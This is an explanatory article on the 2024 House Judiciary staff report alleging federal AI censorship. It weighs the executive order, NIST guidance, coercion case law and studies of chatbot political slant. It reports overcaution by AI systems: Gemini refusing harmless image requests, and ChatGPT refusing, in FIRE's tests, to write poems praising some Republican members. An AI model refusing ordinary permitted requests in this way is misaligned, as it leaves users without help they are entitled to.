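# "Censorship's Next Frontier": the 2024 House Judiciary staff report on federal AI policy

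## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*Censorship's Next Frontier* is a 17-page report on the Biden administration's policy toward artificial intelligence (AI). Republican staff in the U.S. House of Representatives published it on December 18, 2024, arguing that federal work on AI safety, bias and misinformation amounted to an attempt to control speech. Library catalogues list the House Committee on the Judiciary and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government as authors, but no individuals. House Republicans had set up the subcommittee in January 2023 to investigate what they saw as abuses of federal power. Jim Jordan, a Republican from Ohio, chaired both the committee and the subcommittee.

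The staff report came out on December 18, 2024, when Joe Biden had about a month left as president and Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress. The day before, a bipartisan group of House members had released an AI framework with more than 150 findings and recommendations. It called for both guardrails and wider federal use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The staff report was labeled "interim," but the Select Subcommittee finished its work just two days later with the House Judiciary Committee's *Final Report* (2024). The *Final Report* ran to 17,019 pages and drew on 99 depositions and transcribed interviews, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024).

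An interim staff report is a document that a committee's majority staff write during an inquiry. It has no legal force, since no court made its findings and the House did not vote on its text. The House Judiciary Committee's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2024), a formal committee report that Jordan sent to the House to recommend a bill, had an official number, a record of how members voted, a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office and a section of dissenting views. *Censorship's Next Frontier* contains no minority views, although nine of the Select Subcommittee's 21 members in early 2024 were Democrats. Democrats on the committee have sometimes answered a staff report with a paper of their own, such as House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a reply to a staff report of July 2025. Staff reports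 can still have influence outside Congress. Three Supreme Court justices relied on one in a dissent in June 2024.

### From social media to AI

Jordan's inquiry began with social media. On February 15, 2023, he subpoenaed the chief executives of the five largest technology companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. AP's *GOP subpoenas tech CEOs as part of probe into censorship* (2023) presented this as an escalation of a long-promised Republican investigation. Conservatives accused the companies of suppressing their speech in collusion with the Biden White House. Rappler reported at the time that the White House and the major companies rejected the accusation. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024) later narrowed the question to how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded" with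 companies to censor lawful speech. Lawyers call such informal government pressure jawboning.

The staff published their fullest account of White House pressure on tech companies on May 1, 2024, after reading tens of thousands of emails and other nonpublic documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) summarizes it. The staff found that White House officials had pressed Facebook, Google and Amazon for months over posts, videos and books, including some that were true or satirical and didn't break the companies' own rules. By the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their content moderation policies, the rules by which they remove or demote material. The staff argued that the pressure worked because the companies had other business before the administration and wanted to stay on good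 terms with it. That explanation is the part of the May report that matters most for AI, because the December report reuses it.

No court had settled whether the May findings showed a violation of the Constitution. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out an order that had restricted officials' contacts with platforms. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not linked their injuries to the government's conduct, so it did not rule on whether that conduct was constitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, cited the May staff report and called the officials' conduct blatantly unconstitutional.

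The inquiry had first taken up AI a few months earlier, in a staff report dated February 5, 2024 (the House Judiciary Committee lists it under February 6). In it, Jordan's staff accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, of paying for automated tools to censor online speech "at scale" and of trying to hide it. The money came through Track F, a grant program started in 2021 for tools against misinformation. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reports that the Select Subcommittee subpoenaed the agency for its internal records within hours of the release.

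Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee replied the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They defended the research as work on a real danger to public health and democracy, said that scientists and students had received death threats, and called the report a "baseless partisan attack." They also pointed out that oversight of the NSF belongs to their committee, not Jordan's.

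On February 6 the Select Subcommittee held a hearing on AI and censorship. Jordan's opening statement, in the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), already outlined the argument the report would make in December. He went through Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon, then told members that the government now meant to use AI to "limit speech in real time and at scale." Stacey Plaskett of the Virgin Islands, the senior Democrat on the panel, answered that this was the sixth hearing with the same name and much the same subject, and that the majority had given her side the bare minimum of notice. She spent most of her opening statement on a second Trump term, which she considered the real threat of weaponized government, so the two sides hardly debated AI.

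Thomas Massie, a Republican member from Kentucky, added Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on October 30, 2023, to the record that day. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one directed them to work on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Among other things, it asked for safety-test results from the developers of the most powerful models and for action against algorithmic discrimination, which is when an automated system treats people unequally without justification, for example by race or sex. The order was still the center of federal AI policy when the report appeared in December 2024, and the staff made it one of their main targets. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

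In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the Select Subcommittee, calls the December report a "follow-up" to the staff's February report on the NSF. It did grow out of that report, but it covers the government's whole approach to AI rather than one agency's grants.

### The argument

The staff argue that federal officials pressured social media companies, the companies gave way, and so officials can be expected to pressure the companies that build AI. The analogy has some support. All five of the firms whose chiefs Jordan subpoenaed in 2023 later joined the voluntary commitments, a set of pledges on AI safety, security and trust that 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These firms were dealing with the same administration and still had other business with it. But the analogy doesn't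 show that officials actually applied such pressure to AI, so the staff needed separate evidence of that.

They then distinguished two threats, which are easy to run together because both involve AI and both involve censorship.

"AI-powered censorship" is the use of AI to find and suppress what ordinary users post online. Software that classifies text and images can check every post, which human moderators can't do, and can act before a post has spread. Jordan was worried about this kind of censorship when he raised speed and scale at the February hearing, and the whole NSF report was about it too.

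"Censored AI" is the staff's term for a model whose training data or answers have limits that the government helped set. It harms people who ask a chatbot a question, or use it to draft an essay or make a picture, because they get less than the system could have given. This is a newer idea than AI-powered censorship, and most of the policies that the staff attacked in December concern it. A research grant for a misinformation detector is evidence about AI-powered censorship, and federal guidance on bias in chatbots is evidence about censored AI, but each is almost no evidence about the other idea.

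How would one censor a model? The staff described two ways. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and it can reproduce facts and arguments only if something in that text, or something a user later supplies, contains them. Someone who removes a viewpoint from the training data therefore removes it, more or less, from the answers. The other way leaves the data alone and works on the output: developers give the model instructions to refuse certain questions or to steer away from certain answers. In that case the information may still be inside the system, out of the user's reach. (Developers also train models further on people's ratings of their answers, which can have either effect.)

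Both ways are hard to see from outside, which is probably the most interesting part of the staff's case. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually finds out and can complain, but users can't tell when a developer leaves a set of documents out of a training run. Users can see a chatbot refuse to answer, but they can't tell whose idea the refusal was. Developers have many reasons of their own to filter data and block answers, such as removing spam or keeping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, so the existence of a filter doesn't show that an official asked for it.

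That last point matters because the next step in the argument rests on the First Amendment, which restrains government. A private company may make its chatbot as cautious or as opinionated as it likes. The staff argued that people express themselves through AI much as they do through a printing press or a camera, so government limits on such expressive uses are presumptively unconstitutional. Under that presumption, the government can still try to justify a limit in court, but it bears the burden of doing so. Old exceptions, such as those for fraud and defamation, still apply when someone uses a chatbot. The argument then depends on whether federal officials were imposing limits, or causing companies to impose them, and that depends in part on what the law counts as coercion.

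The staff alleged that officials were doing so by three routes. The first was coercing developers through the executive order, the voluntary commitments and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST also housed the AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 to test advanced models. The second was funding, through the NSF grants, which the staff said paid for AI-powered censorship tools. The third was copying the European Union, which had adopted a broad AI law that year, and working with foreign regulators, who are not bound by the First Amendment.

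The allegations do not depend on each other. A reader could accept that the NSF funded tools for suppressing speech and still think that companies made their voluntary commitments freely.

The staff make stronger claims in their headings than in the text beneath them. In one heading, they write that the administration "is coercing" AI developers. In the supporting passages, they write that something "may have" happened, that someone was "likely mindful" of something, or that a policy "could" have an effect. "Could" describes a risk, and "likely mindful" is a guess about what someone was thinking. The guess may well be a good one, since companies do think about what regulators can do to them, and pressure that everybody understands need not leave a paper trail. But in May the same staff had company emails to quote in support of what they said about Facebook and Amazon. Someone who reads only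 the headings of the December report will think it documents coercion of AI developers, when the text supports something closer to a warning.

### The recommendations and the two bills

The staff made four recommendations for federal policy:

1. The government should have no part in private companies' decisions about AI algorithms or datasets where those decisions concern "misinformation" or "bias."
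2. It should not fund research related to censorship.
3. It should not collaborate with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship.
4. It should avoid needless AI regulation that gives officials coercive leverage over developers.

The fourth recommendation goes furthest. The others each name a kind of conduct to stop, but this one gives a reason to be wary of AI regulation in general, including rules unrelated to speech, because officials could use any power over a company as leverage. It follows quite directly from the May 2024 finding about why the platforms gave in. How much regulation it would rule out depends on what counts as "needless." The second recommendation also had a forerunner in a bill to bar federal money for disinformation research grants, the text of which Massie had submitted at the February hearing.

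The staff endorsed two bills, both of them introduced in July 2023, some three months before Biden signed the executive order.

Dan Bishop, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced H.R. 4848, the Censorship Accountability Act, which would let people sue federal employees who violate their First Amendment rights. The committee said the bill was meant to fill a gap in existing law. Section 1983, a Reconstruction-era statute, allows such suits against state and local officials but not federal ones, and the Supreme Court has never allowed First Amendment damages claims against federal officials on its own authority. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Censorship Accountability Act* (2024), a court could also award attorney's fees to the winning side, unless that side is the United States. The bill exempts the president and vice president. The committee conceded in a footnote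 that existing doctrines might still defeat a given plaintiff, including qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law. That could be a serious obstacle in cases about speech involving AI, because courts have established little law there.

The staff described this bill as having "passed." The Judiciary Committee had approved it by 19 votes to 11 on February 29, 2024, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2023), but the full House had not voted on it.

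Jordan's own bill, H.R. 4791, the Free Speech Protection Act, would prohibit federal employees and contractors from directing online platforms to censor speech that the First Amendment protects, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Free Speech Protection Act* (2023). Unlike Bishop's bill, which lets the injured person sue afterward, it forbids the conduct itself. Its sponsors included Mike Johnson of Louisiana, who became Speaker of the House in October 2023. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky introduced the companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Free Speech Protection Act* (2023), which the official record at GovInfo (2023) lists as identical. The House bill went to a subcommittee on communications and technology the day after it was introduced.

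Both bills grew out of the social media inquiry. Bishop's bill does not mention AI, and it would apply to an official who pressured an AI developer only because it covers any First Amendment violation by a federal employee. Jordan's bill is about online platforms, so it fits AI-powered censorship better than decisions about what goes into a model's training data.

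## Were the rules and guidelines it attacks a form of censorship?

Most of the federal policies in the staff's timeline imposed no legal duty on AI companies. Some were guidance that developers could ignore, others were pledges companies had signed, and only Executive Order 14110 led to binding demands. But officials can censor without passing a rule, as the Supreme Court recognized in 1963, so whether these policies were a form of censorship also depends on how officials used them.

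### Guidance and pledges

The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 and labeled it non-binding. Its five principles include protection from algorithmic discrimination. NIST followed in January 2023 with the AI Risk Management Framework, a method that organizations can use to find, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. In July 2024 it published a companion volume for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1. The companion covers 12 risks, including help with biological weapons, leaks of private data, harmful bias and poor "information integrity," and suggests more than 200 actions against them. NIST presents the framework as voluntary and can't fine anyone for ignoring it.

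Voluntary guidance can become mandatory, though. Section 4.3 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the NIST framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. Officials were then to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof." That plan covered systems such as power grids, not chatbots, but it gives the staff some reason to doubt that the framework would stay voluntary.

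Seven companies made the first pledges on July 21, 2023. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an AP story, described the safeguards as brokered by the administration, with some outside oversight of commercial AI systems. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signers promised to test their models, work on ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do. They promised research on bias, according to the list in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. EPIC's complaint was the opposite of the staff's. It argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and pointed out that the White House had given no method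 for enforcing them.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements giving NIST's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest safety improvements. The companies could still release a model that the institute had doubts about. Early access lets officials ask for changes in private, but the agreements did not require developers to change a model's answers.

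### What the executive order required

Section 4.1(a) gave instructions to the government itself, requiring the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce guidelines within 270 days "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards." AI 600-1 was one result. The section also called for guidance on red-teaming, which means testing a system for flaws by attacking it.

Section 4.2(a) did apply to companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to have Commerce require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or escaping human control. Developers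 had to report their training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, including any steps taken in response.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until Commerce set its own conditions. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

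None of this specified what a model could say about politics. Two passages come closest to addressing speech. The interim list of tests to report, which mostly concerned weapons, software flaws and self-replication, also included "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events," a phrase vague enough to cover online persuasion. The order's definition of red-teaming also gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of a flaw. NIST could therefore have written test guidance on discriminatory answers, and a company above the threshold would have had to tell the government how its model did and what it had changed. This is probably the most direct way the order could have turned bias guidance into real pressure.

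Even so, the order required companies only to report their test results, whatever they were. Reporting requirements can still violate the First Amendment. In September 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that required platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But the order's reports dealt mainly with security and weapons, so the comparison supports the staff report's argument only if officials had pushed for the testing to cover opinions.

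Section 7.1(a), on discrimination, directed the Attorney General to help agencies enforce "existing Federal laws" on civil rights where AI was involved, to bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and to consider training for state and local investigators. It created no new offense. These laws mostly govern decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and a bank that turns down applicants because of a biased model isn't expressing a political view.

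The order's opening paragraph listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, but none of these three sections gave an agency power to act against disinformation. Elsewhere, the order directed agencies to guard against "the chilling of First Amendment rights" through misuse of people's data. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

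### Four shortened quotations

The staff also relied on official statements about misinformation, and shortened some of them. The originals don't all hurt their case.

The staff quoted a UK government press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2, 2023), as evidence that the British institute would look at "bias and misinformation." They left out the end of the sentence, which names the most extreme risk, "humanity losing control of AI completely." The omission makes the institute look much more focused on speech than it was. But misinformation was on its list, and the same release quotes Gina Raimondo, then the U.S. Commerce Secretary, saying the British and American institutes would work together "in lockstep." The staff's quotation shows that the institute planned to examine misinformation, but not that this was a priority.

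The staff took two other quotations from AI 600-1. On page 28, NIST suggests tools that "identify patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation." The full sentence is mostly about provenance (where content came from) and checking digital signatures. On page 40, NIST suggests that organizations check a model's output for "potential misinformation," in a list with harmful content, weapons information and intimate images made without consent. The context softens both quotations a little but doesn't change their meaning, since NIST did advise developers to look for misinformation in their models' output.

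"Censorship's Next Frontier" leaves out a passage that would have helped its case more. On page 43 of its document, NIST suggests content filters to prevent "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content." The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), so federal advice to block false answers comes close to what the staff report calls censored AI. It was still advice, though, and developers would have decided for themselves what counted as false. NIST also had an ordinary reason to worry about falsehoods, because language models make things up. Elsewhere, the NIST document gives the example of an invented detail in a patient's medical summary that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

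The last quotation comes from a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024. The staff quoted a passage on misleading images and marked the words they removed only with "[]". The full text, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2024), tells agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. This work "may include" the effects of detecting and labeling both synthetic and authentic content. Its example is the malicious use of AI to make misleading videos or images of political or public figures, including ones "of a strategically damaging or non-consensual intimate nature."

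So the passage is about research, and about labeling content rather than removing it. Targeting faked sexual images is also much easier to defend than targeting political satire. But an official could apply the phrase "strategically damaging" to a lawful parody of a president, and the memorandum doesn't define it in this passage. The staff would have had a better argument if they had quoted the whole sentence and objected to those two words.

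### When pressure becomes coercion

The law on this question starts with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the titles. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional, and that the state could not defend it by calling compliance voluntary when people complied out of fear.

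The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Officials may criticize a view and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not engage in conduct that, in context, reasonably conveys a threat of government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In July 2025 an appeals court held that qualified immunity protected Vullo, so the NRA could not recover damages from her despite its win at the Supreme Court.

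The best evidence that the voluntary commitments involved a threat is a remark by Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, on the day the first companies signed. Zients told NPR that the White House would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments (MPR News, 2023). Jordan cited the remark in a March 2025 letter. Zients was not a regulator, but he ran the White House staff, and the Justice Department was suing Google under antitrust law at the time.

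Zients then said, "At the same time, we do need legislation." A company could take that as an admission that the existing levers were weak, or as a warning that rules were coming. MPR News noted that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to account. But two months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action," which a company deciding whether to sign had strong reason to take into account.

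Under *Vullo*, the purpose of the pressure also matters, and the staff's case is much weaker on that point. Zients spoke of enforcing promises on testing, security and disclosure. Threatening a company so that it tests a model for bioweapon risks may be heavy-handed, but it doesn't suppress an opinion. The pledge on bias research is the closest to speech, but it didn't commit anyone to removing a viewpoint. To show that the pledges were censorship under current law, the staff would need evidence that officials used them to remove particular ideas from a model.

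The staff also cited a broader concern from Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). In *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff* (2024), prepared for the February hearing, he warned that regulatory power over AI gives officials leverage over expression. FIRE defends speakers of any political persuasion, so it's hard to dismiss this as a Republican talking point. The warning applies to every administration, even if no one has misused the leverage yet, and it is a reason to draft AI rules narrowly.

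In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the Trump administration from treating the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Lin found that officials had likely retaliated against it for saying so in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The dispute was about the company's own public stance rather than a chatbot's answers, but it illustrates the danger Lukianoff described better than anything in the text of the Biden pledges.

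An ordinary user who wanted to challenge censored AI would also have to prove that the government caused the censorship. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed on this point because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often begun before officials contacted them. A chatbot user would find this even harder to prove, because they can't see what caused a refusal. A developer could more easily show that the government had threatened it, but it would have to be willing to sue the government.

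### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The staff compared AI to a printing press or a camera. Courts have partly accepted this comparison for people who use AI to express themselves. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in California, struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content on First Amendment grounds. The case arose from a parody video of Kamala Harris, and the ruling suggests that political parody doesn't lose its protection just because someone used AI to help make it.

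First Amendment protection is less certain for the answers that a model produces by itself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on this question in a lawsuit against Character.AI. The plaintiff was a mother whose 14-year-old son had used the company's chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the mother's claims. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question in that case.

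Developers can also argue that designing a model's answers is an editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would hold if an AI made the selection. The argument would help the staff's case by protecting developers from officials who wanted different answers, but it would also protect developers' own filters, including ones that conservatives find biased.

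### The laws in Europe and Colorado

The staff warned against copying the European Union, whose AI Act, they wrote, lets officials ban any model they consider too risky. But the law's bans, in Article 5, cover a fixed list of practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Officials can't add to the list on their own judgment.

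Other parts of the law give the claim more support. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where that is "necessary and appropriate," and a provider that refuses risks a fine. National authorities have similar powers over AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These powers come with procedures and conditions, so "any model they consider too risky" overstates them, but a European regulator can get a model off the market. Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine providers of those models starts in August 2026.

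The staff also objected to Colorado's AI Act of May 2024. The law mainly covers "consequential decisions" in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care, and does not set general rules for what a chatbot may say. Developers and users of AI systems that help make those decisions must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the law defines as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact.

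The Colorado law does have one provision that the staff could fairly worry about. It exempts chatbots that only give information or answer questions, if they have a use policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. This gives developers a legal incentive to adopt a speech rule, and "harmful" is vague. The law also gives companies that follow NIST's risk framework a possible defense against enforcement, so state law attaches legal consequences to voluntary federal guidance. In August 2025, Colorado lawmakers delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, while they argued over how to rewrite it.

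Not all House Republicans shared the staff's view of this work. The House AI task force, made up of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, published its report the day before the staff's. It treated discriminatory decisions by AI as a real problem, told agencies to guard against them, and supported technical standards and evaluations, the kind of work NIST does. The task force was mostly concerned with decisions about people, while the staff were concerned with model output. NIST's guidance used "bias" for both, and the agency acknowledged in a footnote that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as harm.

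## Is there evidence that federal pressure or money led to censorship?

Evidence that federal pressure or money led to censorship needs an official request, a company that acted on it, and lawful speech that fewer people saw. The AI examples in the December report all lack at least one of these. Lee Fang, an investigative journalist invited by Republicans, described a case with all three at the February 2024 hearing, though it did not involve AI. According to his testimony in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, a federal cybersecurity agency received a tip about a New York Times reporter's tweet on slow vote counting in Green Bay, Wisconsin. The tip was inaccurate, but the agency still asked Twitter to restrict the tweet, and Twitter hid it from most users. The case concerned a presidential vote count, so it must have happened while Donald Trump was president.

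### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google let users of its chatbot, Gemini, generate pictures of people. Later that month, users were posting odd results. A request for German soldiers from 1943 produced a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-era uniforms, and a request for American senators of the 1800s produced Black and Native American women. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google disabled images of people on February 22 and began restoring them in late August.

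Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, explained the failure the next day. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to look alike. Google had not accounted for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

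The staff suggested that federal pressure "may have caused" the images. Some of the federal actions came early enough to have played a role. By February 2024, Google had signed the voluntary commitments, which included research on bias, and Biden had issued his executive order. But NIST didn't publish its guidance on generative AI until that July, so the guidance can't have caused the images.

Footnote 60 of the staff report is a bigger problem for the claim. In it, a Google employee says that external testing was the only commitment the company was not already meeting. If so, Google was already working on bias when it signed, and the pledge could have changed who tested its models but probably not its wish to show varied faces. The employee may have had a reason to make the company's practices look well established, or Google may have begun its bias work earlier to please Washington. But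 the second possibility would place the pressure before the pledges, and the staff would then need evidence from that time.

Google also had its own reasons. In 2015 its photo app labeled two Black people as gorillas, which embarrassed the company for years. Image models trained on web pictures tend to draw chief executives as white men, and customers complain. In July 2022, OpenAI adjusted its image generator, DALL-E 2, to produce more varied people when prompts didn't mention race or sex. That was three months before the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a year before any company signed a pledge. Gemini's images also seem more likely to have come from a commercial fix that Google applied far too crudely than from federal pressure.

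Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised more testing before future launches. More testing might have caught the problem, and according to the employee, testing was the only thing the commitments had added.

The staff had internal emails from Facebook and Amazon that mentioned the White House. For Gemini, they had only a sequence of events and a possible motive. A similar email from Google, or a message from an official about how Gemini should draw people, would have been stronger evidence of federal pressure.

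### The ChatGPT poems

At the February hearing, Greg Lukianoff of FIRE said his organization had asked ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country, and it refused. He said FIRE then tried the same request for every member of the committee, and ChatGPT refused only for Republicans. He named Jordan and Dan Bishop as members it refused to write about, and said Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman got generic poems.

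Stacey Plaskett's staff tried it themselves, during the hearing or shortly before, by asking ChatGPT for poems about politicians. Plaskett offered one about Jordan for the record and read "In the halls of Congress, where debates ignite" before Jordan cut her off and accepted it without hearing the rest. By the end of the day she had entered 12 poems, all from ChatGPT 3.5. Eleven praised Republicans, one for each Republican on the panel except Warren Davidson, including Bishop, Gaetz and Hageman. The twelfth praised Plaskett.

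The staff repeated Lukianoff's testimony in their December report but left out the poems, which were in the committee's own hearing record. A reader would therefore think that ChatGPT wouldn't praise these Republicans, when the committee had proof that it sometimes would.

Plaskett's poems don't refute Lukianoff, though. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and grant the same request later. Lukianoff expected this objection and told Bishop that the answers would vary between attempts, that FIRE had kept screenshots, and that the inconsistency always favored the same side. Plaskett's titles show which version her staff used, but not how many attempts they made or whether they discarded any refusals. The wording also differed slightly, since FIRE asked "why" a member was the best politician and Plaskett's staff asked "how."

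FIRE's result could have occurred by chance. If the "committee" was the 21-member Select Subcommittee, with 12 Republicans, and refusals struck members at random, two refusals would both land on Republicans about 31 percent of the time (12/21 × 11/20). If the two generic poems also count as slights, the chance of all four landing on Republicans falls to about 8 percent. That is suggestive, but it depends on a subjective judgment about which poems were generic. A proper test would put each request to the same version many times in fresh conversations, and have people who couldn't see the names rate the poems.

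Researchers have since done much better tests. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test closer to the poems, with 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. One of Anthropic's own models graded the responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. Lukianoff was right that political slant existed, and it varied a good deal between companies, though newer models have replaced all of those tested.

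None of this shows that the government caused the slant, and some of it suggests otherwise. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI* (2023), Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues gave ChatGPT 630 political statements and found that it leaned toward left-libertarian positions. They posted their results in early January 2023, before NIST issued its risk framework and half a year before OpenAI signed the White House pledges. In the 2025 study, people also saw a leftward slant in the models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which never signed the pledges.

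David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots a set of political orientation tests, and most scored left of center. Models trained only on raw text scored near the center, although their answers were often incoherent. This suggests that much of the slant comes from fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples and ratings of good answers. An official who wanted to shape a model's politics would probably have to influence that stage, which happens inside the company.

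Lukianoff blamed developers. He said that "my side of the political fence" was building its bias into the technology, and that elite college graduates with poor ideas about free speech were writing it. He also worried about government, mainly because heavy regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI and keep less biased competitors out. The staff could fairly use this worry as an argument against regulation, but it is much weaker support for their claim that regulation had already biased AI's answers.

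### Four tools that the NSF paid for

The staff had more documents on the National Science Foundation, where the question is whether federal money led to censorship. In September 2021 the agency gave 12 teams $750,000 each under Track F. A year later it chose six of them for another $5 million each, bringing the total to $39 million. The staff's February 2024 report concentrated on four projects that together received $13 million. These projects differed a lot in how close they came to removing anyone's posts.

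WiseDex, from the University of Michigan, came closest. Social media companies have rules against harmful misinformation but enforce them unevenly, especially in languages other than English. WiseDex was meant to use AI and the judgments of ordinary people to flag more of the posts that broke a platform's rules. In a promotional video described by The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities, the platform then attached a warning to the flagged posts or removed them. The examples were posts portraying approved COVID-19 vaccines as potentially dangerous.

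In notes from its first pitch to the NSF, the team said its service would help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship." Republicans repeatedly quoted this line at the hearing, with good reason, since the researchers had chosen the word "censorship" themselves. In other slides, the team promised companies good publicity and a way to "get people off our backs." It seems to have been speaking from the point of view of its intended customers, who were tired of being blamed for their decisions. Even so, it was offering to help companies avoid responsibility for decisions about speech and asking taxpayers to pay for the work.

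The NSF then declined to fund the second phase of WiseDex, the project behind the most damaging quotation in the February report. WiseDex got only its first $750,000, less than 2 percent of the Track F money, and Paul Resnick, who directed it, said in 2025 that it was "not currently active," according to The Federalist's *After Trump’s Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing*.

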